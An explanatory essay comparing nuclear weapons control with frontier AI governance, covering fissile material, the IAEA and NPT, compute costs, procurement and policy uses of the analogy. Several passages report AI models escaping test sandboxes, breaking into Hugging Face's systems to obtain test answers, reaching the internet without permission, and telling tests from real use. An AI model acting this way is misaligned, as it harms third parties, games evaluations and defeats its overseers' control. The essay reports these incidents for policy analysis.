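# Nuclear Analogies for Advanced AI and the State's Capacity to Buy and Judge Technology

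## Nuclear control, frontier AI and government purchasing: the basics

The nuclear analogy is the argument that governments should treat advanced AI much as they treat nuclear weapons or nuclear power, because it resembles them in some respect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The ideas that scholars and politicians borrow include control of essential materials, international inspection, deterrence between rival states, safety regulation and a government-run project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. All of them began as ways to handle one physical process, the splitting of heavy atoms, when governments did or directed most of the work. Advanced AI, by contrast, is built by private companies, and governments mainly regulate and buy it. Whether the nuclear policies would work for AI therefore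 depends partly on physics and computing, and partly on how well governments can test, buy and supervise technology they do not make.

### What a bomb needs

A nuclear explosion comes from a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain this reaction in a bomb. The same reaction can run slowly in a reactor to make electricity. *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, warns that some countries use civil nuclear programmes to disguise the pursuit of nuclear weapons.

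Besides the nuclear material, a state that wants a bomb needs a design, the non-nuclear parts that set the material off, and a way to deliver the weapon. Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), an excerpt from a guide to the spread of nuclear weapons, describes these requirements. Most states today could design an early type of atomic bomb, and American college students have drawn up plausible plans from unclassified information, but a weapon that an army would trust requires a technical team with special facilities. The non-nuclear parts are difficult to make because high explosives must squeeze the core evenly and electronic circuits must fire them at exactly the right instant. Iraq worked on these parts for several years before the 1991 Gulf War without succeeding. Delivery by aircraft, ship or truck is comparatively easy, but a missile warhead must be small and able to survive the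 flight.

Carnegie calls fissile material "the major technical barrier" to building a bomb. The quantities needed are small but hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, assumes that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, though a technically advanced state might manage with 5 or 3 kilograms respectively. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Because the different forms of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, a plant has to separate them by a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a reactor has to produce it from uranium fuel, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from the highly radioactive used fuel.

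The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 84 per cent went to two sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, took 4 per cent. In 1996 prices, the project itself cost more than $21 billion, while the Army Air Forces spent $76 million modifying 46 bombers and training their crews. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) uses the figures to argue that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research, contrary to the usual story of brilliant physicists. He adds that Germany's scientists were not so far behind in their understanding,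 but Germany never came close to the industrial stage.

These shares come from a rushed first attempt. The project paid for three methods of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work, whereas a later programme could pick one. Design was also difficult. In 1944 the scientists found that their simplest design, which worked for uranium, would not work for plutonium, and they had to develop a far more complex one. Still, producing the fissile material was the step that a state could not skip or improvise, and it needed large plants that were hard to hide, so nuclear control came to concentrate on it.

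### Nuclear institutions, 1942 to 1975

Scientists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible. The Army Corps of Engineers took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the federal government forced owners and Native American tribes off the land it wanted for three sites, hired private contractors, and told very few of the project's workers what they were working on. The project did not have enough fissile material for the first bombs until mid-1945. The Army tested one on 16 July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

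Congress then chose state ownership of the technology in peacetime. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission owned all fissile material in the country and every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb, except small research facilities. Nobody could possess or transfer the material without its authority. Companies could run government plants under contract, but each contract had to require them to report on their work, accept frequent inspection and follow the Commission's security rules. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal from the same period for international control, failed at the United Nations.

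This near-total ownership loosened as hopes for nuclear electricity grew. In December 1953 President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations General Assembly, proposing an international agency for peaceful nuclear technology, and in 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that made commercial nuclear power possible. The agency, the IAEA, was established on 29 July 1957. The IAEA's *History* describes its mission as both promoting and controlling the atom. The agency exercises this control through safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

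Safeguards gained much of their present reach from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers commit to the goal of disarmament, and all parties are to have access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), 191 states have joined, more than have joined any other arms agreement.

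The United States did not have a separate nuclear safety regulator until almost thirty years after it first built nuclear weapons. The AEC was responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and making it safe, and during the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. According to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted different agencies to do the two jobs by 1974. Congress abolished the AEC, and the NRC, which licenses and oversees civilian reactors, began work on 19 January 1975.

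### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, images and other data rather than writing rules for its behaviour. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and during training a program adjusts the strengths of the connections between them to correct the network's mistakes. These strengths are numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds that the largest reported models have stayed near a trillion weights for three years, although the leading companies have stopped reporting the sizes of theirs. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

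A developer needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled staff to produce a model's weights. Most of the computing power (compute) for a new model has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model takes in its broad base of information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The data come largely from the internet, and workers and software clean them and remove duplicates. Algorithms are the methods for training and running the model, and improvements in them have recently accounted for much of the progress. Developers now improve models considerably by training them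 further after pre-training and by having them work through problems in explicit steps before answering. The second method moves some of the demand for chips from building models to using them.

None of these inputs dominates the cost of frontier AI as fissile material dominated the cost of the Manhattan Project. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the full development cost of several leading models and put computing hardware at 47 to 64 per cent, research staff, including their equity, at 29 to 49 per cent, and energy at only 2 to 6 per cent. These figures are old for the field, and total costs have grown enormously since. But they suggest that a government which controlled the chips would control the largest single input and still lack control over much else, especially the research staff.

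AI also differs from nuclear technology in how easily it can be copied. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions researchers who have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a strong model to copy from, so it cannot push the frontier forward, but it spreads abilities quickly and cheaply. Some companies also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models help researchers and smaller firms, but nobody can recall them once they are released. Other developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

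### Who builds the models, and what they can do

Companies build almost all notable AI models. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, one to a university, and the rest to collaborations and other bodies. The United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. Governments build very few. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, counted 51 notable models from firms in 2023 and two from governments.

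*AI Chip Users* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, names five American developers as having the most compute in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, compete with fewer resources and often publish their models' weights. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so many AI chips are used by businesses that are not training frontier models.

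By the end of 2025 leading models answered graduate-level science questions as well as experts did, and two had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. Companies were also selling AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence runs to the end of 2025, cites an estimate that the software tasks agents can complete double in complexity about every seven months. Its list of things models could not yet do was out of date by late 2026. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month. Epoch's overview page, *Leading AI companies*, puts the best open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities.

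### State capacity and procurement

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. A law against dangerous models has little force if no official can tell whether a model is dangerous. The usual way to find out is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluations are difficult even for specialists. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

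Procurement is how a government buys goods and services. Typically, the government states what it needs, studies the market, writes the requirements, invites and judges bids, signs a contract, tests what arrives, manages the supplier, and finally renews or ends the deal. A smart buyer is a public body with enough in-house expertise to specify, test and manage what it buys. A public body without that expertise relies on the seller's account of the product and may end up in lock-in, where it depends so heavily on one supplier that leaving is costly.

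Purchasing matters more for frontier AI than it did for the bomb because private companies develop and fund frontier AI themselves. Private firms worked on the bomb too, but Washington commissioned and paid for it, and after 1946 it owned the fissile material and the plants where contractors made it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A year at that rate would cost about as much as the entire Manhattan Project, which Wellerstein puts at $30 billion in 2012 prices. AI companies also decide what to disclose. For several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, outsiders do not know the size of the model or of its training data. A ministry that buys access through an API does not get the weights, and it can inspect only what the law or its contract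 allows, whereas the AEC could send its own employees into plants it owned. Governments can still legislate, and they could in principle take the companies over, but for now they buy AI from them as customers.

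## How far the risks of advanced AI resemble those of nuclear weapons

Many of the people who build advanced AI fear that it could do far worse than disappoint its buyers, which would give governments reason to be more than ordinary customers. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

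The AI extinction statement compares priorities, and signing it committed nobody to the view that AI works like a bomb. It gives no probability of extinction, no date and no remedy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the danger came from future, more advanced systems. In the release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed, and that the world should put as much effort into AI as it had put into successfully reducing the risk of nuclear war. In an email quoted in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, he gave a simpler reason for publishing the statement, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". It is harder to tell what the other signers had in mind, because the short text let people with quite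 different fears sign it. The organisers kept it short because experts found it difficult to voice their worst fears.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument behind the sentence runs roughly like this:

1. Developers may well build AI systems that could cause deaths on the scale of a nuclear war, or worse.
2. Nobody can guarantee that such systems will stay under human control, or that people who want to do harm will not get hold of them.
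3. Rival companies and states will go on building them anyway, since each expects the others to.
4. Governments ought to give a technology with those features the same priority as nuclear war.

It follows that governments should give advanced AI that priority. The nuclear analogy also needs the premise that policies which worked for nuclear weapons would work for AI, and the 2023 statement does not contain it. Someone can accept the four steps and reject this premise. Klyman and Piliero come close to this position. They agree that AI poses catastrophic risks, but they think governments should mostly agree on rules of behaviour instead of trying to restrict access to the technology.

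The investor Marc Andreessen rejects the argument at its first two steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the premises in disputes about AI risk, attributes two main objections to him. He objects that nobody can test the claim that AI might destroy humanity, so it is closer to religion than to science. He also objects that the claim contradicts itself, because it describes a machine clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could send it off course.

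The first objection has some force, because no experiment can show that a future system would kill everyone, and any figure for the likelihood is a judgement. But nobody can run a test nuclear war either, and governments still plan around estimates of one. The second objection looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the test's answers. The models combined high skill with a very narrow aim, which Andreessen finds contradictory.

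Another objection is that AI could threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the argument formally. Reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the threat, and societies have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so they need not spend much on scenarios about superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task). The paper notes that this last inference is open to debate. Nuclear history also counts against it. The risk of nuclear war also arises from human error and malice, but governments built institutions specifically for nuclear technology rather than waiting for people to improve.

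### Testing the likenesses

The comparison between advanced AI and nuclear weapons rests on the scale of possible harm. Around 1960, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union might kill as many as 160 million Americans, according to Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*. Kahn nonetheless expected most survivors to lead normal and happy lives. Scientists later raised the possibility of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests worldwide. The Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025) describes this as the end of civilisation within months or years. It is less clear how large a war would cause a nuclear winter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked experts whether any limited exchange would stay below that threshold, given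 the risk of escalation.

How nuclear weapons kill is known, but the upper limit of the harm they could do is uncertain. With AI, both are uncertain. The usual candidates for how AI could cause such harm are help with biological weapons, attacks on power grids and other infrastructure, and systems that escape their makers' control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates literal extinction from the collapse of civilisation. The distinction is useful because evidence that AI could cause collapse would not establish that it could cause extinction. The worst case for AI may be as bad as the worst case for nuclear weapons, but less is known about it.

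AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use, with peaceful and harmful applications. Nuclear technology has a fairly firm line between the two. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium and without extracting plutonium, and Klyman and Piliero point out that the United States has based nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries on this separation. They overstate how clean the line is, since some states have hidden weapons work behind civil programmes. Still, an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. AI has no similar property to measure, because the same system could help a scientist make new drug compounds or a terrorist make a nerve poison.

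Competition between powers over AI resembles the nuclear arms race less closely than the term "AI arms race" suggests. Most scholars in Hatz's review decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses across the economy. They prefer "technology race" and reserve "arms race" for military uses. A technology race can still be dangerous. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of a patent race, in which being first brings an advantage. In that model, spending on safety can raise the overall danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. The danger is especially high when rivals are closely matched.

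Theft may be a worse problem for AI than it was for the bomb. Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its security, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz summarises, concludes that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even under the same precautions. Ord therefore argues against postponing safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, since a leading team would have little time before its rivals caught up. Copying a model's weights also gives a thief the finished product, while a state that stole a bomb design still had to produce its own fissile material.

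Inventors have warned about both technologies. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Rebecca Gibbons, 2026), an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, notes that Einstein later called signing Szilard's 1939 letter his biggest regret. Hinton and Bengio now warn about a technology they helped to create. Szilard's letter was speculation too, almost six years before the first nuclear test, which is a reason not to dismiss such warnings as speculation, as people sometimes do. But Szilard is only one case of an inventor who turned out to be right, and his warning concerned a reaction that physicists could soon test in a laboratory.

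Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons the bomb's makers gave for continuing their work, and found them eerily similar to what AI developers say today. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will very probably build it. That supports the third premise, about rivals, but it supports the first only if the technology works.

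### What AI does that a bomb does not

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first object that AI has no single effect comparable to a bomb's explosion. They note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that weapons are the use that matters most to states. AI has uses in almost every sector, which makes it more like electricity or industrialisation. A policy that kept AI scarce would therefore sacrifice far more benefits than one that keeps plutonium scarce. Horowitz and Kahn also maintain that AI is not a weapon at all. That claim was easier to accept in June 2025, when they made it, than after the break-in at Hugging Face, because software that can enter a company's servers without a human attacker is more like a weapon than electricity is.

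The difference that most directly affects control is that AI models are easier to copy. Moving reactors, fuel or centrifuges across a border is hard to hide, and every additional bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a model's weights travel as a file. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the consequences of AI and nuclear technology, not their physics, but still treats the speed of spread as the key difference. It argues that models spread cheaply once somebody releases the weights, so rules have to work at the speed of software. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on new data) can easily and cheaply remove its safety restrictions.

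AI capability also grows by degrees. Horowitz and Kahn call the value of nuclear weapons binary, because owning even one old, crude weapon transforms a state's position. AI's value depends on how well it performs, so a state with the second-best model still has most of the benefit. Klyman and Piliero list a related difference, that the advantages of AI do not level off. A country that can already destroy its rival gains little from more warheads, whereas a better model may always be worth having.

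Because advanced AI has no clear threshold, rivals' progress is hard to monitor. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft carried paper filters that caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, in Kazakhstan. Even then, some American officials refused to believe the evidence. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, uses this example to argue that no comparable method will detect the first superintelligence, and that its own makers may take a while to recognise it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might one day give its first owner a lasting, all-or-nothing lead, but they regard the idea as vague and unproven.

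Models can also act in ways nobody ordered. To prevent this, developers have to keep a system's goals compatible with what its operators want, which researchers call the alignment problem. The Modern War Institute essay finds no nuclear counterpart to this problem. Even the doomsday device that people feared in the Cold War was a crude object that somebody might trigger by mistake. Nuclear safety ultimately depends on controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI developers have to control both people and a system that might outwit them.

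Finally, AI has not had a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. When diplomats began to negotiate over atomic energy, the destruction of two cities had already shown that the danger was real. The lack of such a disaster affects the politics of AI risk more than the truth of the argument. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, retold in Russian by the news site Minval Politika in 2026, considers recent reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had left test environments and reached the internet without permission. The reports alarmed Washington, and OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*). But the essay doubts that the incidents can sustain political pressure for lasting oversight, because they were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale harm.

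### Surety

American nuclear planners use the term "surety" for their obligation to the public to keep weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", in the wording of the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*. In practice, this means that nobody unauthorised can get a weapon and none goes off by accident. Armed forces guard the warheads, and technical systems block unauthorised use. Gibbons asks whether AI companies could meet this standard, and she thinks their business prevents them. A nuclear arsenal serves its purpose while under guard, whereas an AI company earns money by getting its product to as many users as possible, as fast as possible, and some of those users will have bad intentions.

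Gibbons grants that companies have taken modest steps, such as giving one powerful Anthropic model only to trusted organisations at first so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. She wants much more: stricter security around tests, delays before the public gets more capable models, and tight limits on AI that improves itself. She argues that if the models pose the threat some experts describe, governments should hold them to the nuclear standard. The July incident makes her doubt that anyone could meet that standard.

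Her argument works best against open-weight models, which nobody guards after release, and needs some qualification for closed ones. A company that sells access through an API keeps the weights, can monitor what customers ask for, and can cut a customer off. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because nobody sells the use of a warhead. So a company might protect its weights about as well as a government protects a bomb and still fail the rest of the test, since thousands of strangers use the model every minute and the model itself may do something unexpected. Commercial pressure is only part of the reason for that unexpected behavior, since a state laboratory with no customers would face the same alignment problem.

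"Positive control" also raises the question of who holds that control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons compares this with one chief executive's power to release a model that others might misuse to harm millions. Neither arrangement is reassuring, but voters choose presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse their unlawful orders, whereas a chief executive answers to investors. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for government power to stop the release of risky models.

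Permissive action links are coded locks that keep anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has said that the United States needs to find an equivalent for AI that it would want its competitors to use too. This is difficult partly for political reasons. Hatz reports research by Jeffrey Ding showing that countries find it harder to share complicated safety technology, since explaining it can reveal secrets. It is also technically difficult, because a lock on a bomb has only one function to block, while a model has a vast number of functions, the harmless ones overlap with the dangerous ones, and fine-tuning can undo the block.

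### Worse than the bomb, or slower

People who fear AI most tend to accept that it differs from nuclear weapons, but they argue that the differences make it more dangerous. A warhead cannot copy itself, improve its own design or outthink the people guarding it. Physicists understand why it explodes and can calculate how large the explosion will be. When someone on the Manhattan Project worried that the first test might set fire to the atmosphere, physicists ruled this out by calculation, with a wide margin. No AI developer can do a similar calculation for a new model. They add that even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave some people alive, and that someone would have to order it.

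These points are mostly accurate, but the conclusion depends on which systems they describe. A model that improves itself without help and outthinks everyone guarding it is still a forecast, though a less remote one than it was in 2023, while nuclear missiles are ready to launch today. "Worse" also combines two questions, how much harm a technology could do and how likely that harm is. Someone could reasonably believe that AI could do more harm at worst but that nuclear war is the more likely disaster this year. The argument is sounder on how little developers can know in advance, because the Manhattan Project could check its worst fear by calculation, whereas AI developers have to build and test their systems first.

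In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that the 2023 statement encourages people to picture the danger of AI as sudden and total, like a missile launch. They warn that such all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race. They prefer the comparison with nuclear winter, in which harm spreads from one global system to another in ways that are hard to predict. They think AI is already causing this kind of harm through disinformation that breeds distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that undermine a shared sense of reality.

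The comparison with nuclear winter describes how slow harm from AI could come about well, but its size rather poorly. Nuclear winter is slower than a blast, but by most accounts it would starve people within a few years, and nothing on Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's list is nearly as severe. It also begins with a decision to fire weapons, so a government that prevents the war prevents the winter. Slow harm from AI instead builds up through millions of ordinary uses, which leaves no decision-maker to deter. The Modern War Institute essay partly reconciles the slow and sudden pictures of AI risk. It suggests that advanced AI may take decades to change societies, as broad technologies such as electricity did, but that a sudden military advantage from superintelligence remains possible. The two pictures may describe different AI systems.

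### Which remedies need which likeness

A remedy borrowed from nuclear history does not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons in every respect. Licensing, for instance, requires a developer to show in advance that a risk stays below a set limit, which is possible only if someone can predict how the system will behave. Material controls do not require such predictions, but unlike licensing they depend on a scarce material, with chips as the suggested counterpart to uranium.

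| Property | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Borrowed remedy that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Every bomb needs fissile material, which only costly plants can make | Training needs many specialised chips, but better algorithms reduce the number | Control of materials |
| Cost of a copy | Each new weapon needs its own fissile material | A copy of the weights costs almost nothing | Control of materials; inspection, which needs something to count |
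| Line between civil and military use | Inspectors can measure enrichment | The same model serves both | Inspection under a treaty like the NPT |
| Strategic value | One bomb transforms a state's position | Value rises with performance | Deterrence |
| Sign of a breakthrough | A test leaves radioactive traces | No agreed sign exists | Deterrence; checks on a treaty |
| Builder | Governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies | State ownership; a new Manhattan Project |
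| Behaviour | Physicists can calculate the effect | Developers cannot fully predict it | Licensing and safety regulation |
| Proof of harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No mass deaths so far | Treaties, and any strict control that needs public support |

Some of these entries could change. Superintelligence might give AI the all-or-nothing value that nuclear weapons have, and a government could take over the companies. A catastrophe would supply the missing proof of harm, though the effect of such proof is easy to exaggerate. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when leaders seriously considered proposals for international control that would normally have looked naive. The physicist Niels Bohr took the idea to Churchill and Roosevelt before the first atomic bomb was dropped. After Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan brought it to the United Nations, but the plan still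 failed.

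## Who compares AI to nuclear weapons, and what the comparison is used to argue

Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but the nuclear comparison seems to have become the dominant one, as Gibbons observes in War on the Rocks. The people who use it agree that AI matters a great deal but disagree about what governments should do, and each can find an episode in nuclear history that supports their preferred policy.

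### Company heads

In 2019 Bill Gates compared AI with nuclear technology because both were "promising and dangerous", according to AI Frontiers. By 2023 the heads of AI companies were using the comparison to propose regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international body like the IAEA for work on superintelligence. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and limit deployment of the most powerful models, according to Rinaldi's *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA* (2026). The three wanted superintelligence to be developed safely and thought that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult. Altman has also suggested a domestic counterpart, an NRC for AI, according to Klyman and Piliero in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Both proposals treat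 AI more like a power station than a bomb, since companies would keep building it under supervision. Established companies also lose less from inspections than newcomers do, so the details of such proposals deserve scrutiny.

Klyman and Piliero also quote Elon Musk, who said that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. His claim is stronger than Altman's, but it does not specify what governments should do. Musk's companies kept building AI. In September 2026, he, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Dario Amodei's call for developers to improve their models more slowly, according to Mint's *AI ‘dangerous on level of nuclear weapons’*.

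Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff at Anthropic and has compared himself with Szilard. His best-known use of the analogy concerned chips. President Trump had just allowed Nvidia, the American chip designer, to sell its H200 processors to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei called this "crazy" and said, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He argued that the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips and would be giving that lead away. According to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), he added that it was like bragging that Boeing had made the casings, apparently mocking the idea that a sale is good for America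 because an American company profits.

Amodei's remark conveys the danger of selling chips to China better than it describes the sale itself. A chip is an input, so uranium or enrichment equipment would be a closer match than a finished weapon. China also already has strong AI companies, unlike North Korea when it was seeking its first bomb. Amodei's motives are mixed. Fewer chips for Chinese developers would help Anthropic, but his remark also criticised Nvidia, a major investor in Anthropic.

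### Officials and politicians

Officials in Washington have mostly used the comparison to argue for speed. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Trump and the Energy Department have since repeated versions of the phrase, according to Angry Planet's *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for racing, because Germany, the rival it was meant to beat, never came close to building a bomb. The slogan is also hard to reconcile with the administration's approval of the H200 sales.

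By mid-2026 the administration was using the comparison to defend restrictions. On 12 June it imposed an export control on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to cut off access to them. No government had made a company withdraw a frontier model before. Two weeks later the administration let a small group of American partners use Mythos again. On the same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with very limited access, after agreeing to let the government vet its partners one by one. On 30 June the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, told a conference run by Amazon's cloud business that it would be "not misplaced" to call such models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* described this as a tacit defence of the new controls. Critics called the orders, which came with very little explanation,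 a de facto licensing scheme.

In January, Amodei used the nuclear comparison to ask for tighter export controls on Nvidia's chips. Five months later, a senior official used it to defend an export control on Anthropic's own models. Amodei wants governments to be able to stop risky releases, but he and Altman had asked for supervision under rules, and the government instead gave orders with little explanation. The analogy supports either approach, because the United States has licensed reactors publicly through the NRC and also ran the Manhattan Project in secret.

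Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, uses the comparison to argue for regulation. On 20 September 2026 he told ABC News (*Gov. Pritzker*, 2026) that AI was dangerous "on the level of nuclear weapons" and called for national rules and cooperation with allies. He did not support Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence because he thought a ban could not succeed. Ten days later he opened an essay in The Contrarian, *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm*, with President Johnson signing the NPT in 1968. He offers as a foundation an Illinois law, much more modest than a treaty, that requires large AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

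Others want a treaty. Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for an international agreement with inspections, modelled on the arms deals between Washington and Moscow. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He also asked for a rule, stricter than the NPT, that would bar all companies and states from developing AI systems capable of large-scale harm. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such agreements in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, though they start from a premise Khanna could accept, that AI may greatly increase a state's power.

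### How one comparison supports opposite policies

Nuclear history includes a race, a treaty, a licensing agency, export controls and a great deal of secrecy, so the phrase "nuclear weapons" alone doesn't show which of these a speaker has in mind. Wright's policy comes from 1942 to 1945, when the United States was trying to be first, and Khanna's comes from the decades after both superpowers had large arsenals. Wright treats AI as a prize, while Khanna treats it as a danger that rivals share. In his remark about North Korea, Amodei treats chips as the weapon, but elsewhere he has described the most powerful models as nuclear material that could be turned into weapons.

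People use nuclear history to argue both for and against secrecy in AI. Before the war, Szilard tried to persuade fellow physicists to keep their work on fission secret, and some AI researchers look to his efforts as a precedent. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz summarises, found that his success was limited or ambiguous. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm by weakening an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Rinaldi draws a lesson of openness from the United States' practice of publishing figures on its nuclear stockpile and fissile material. He suggests that, before using a risky AI system, the country should likewise disclose which dangers it tested for and which findings would stop deployment.

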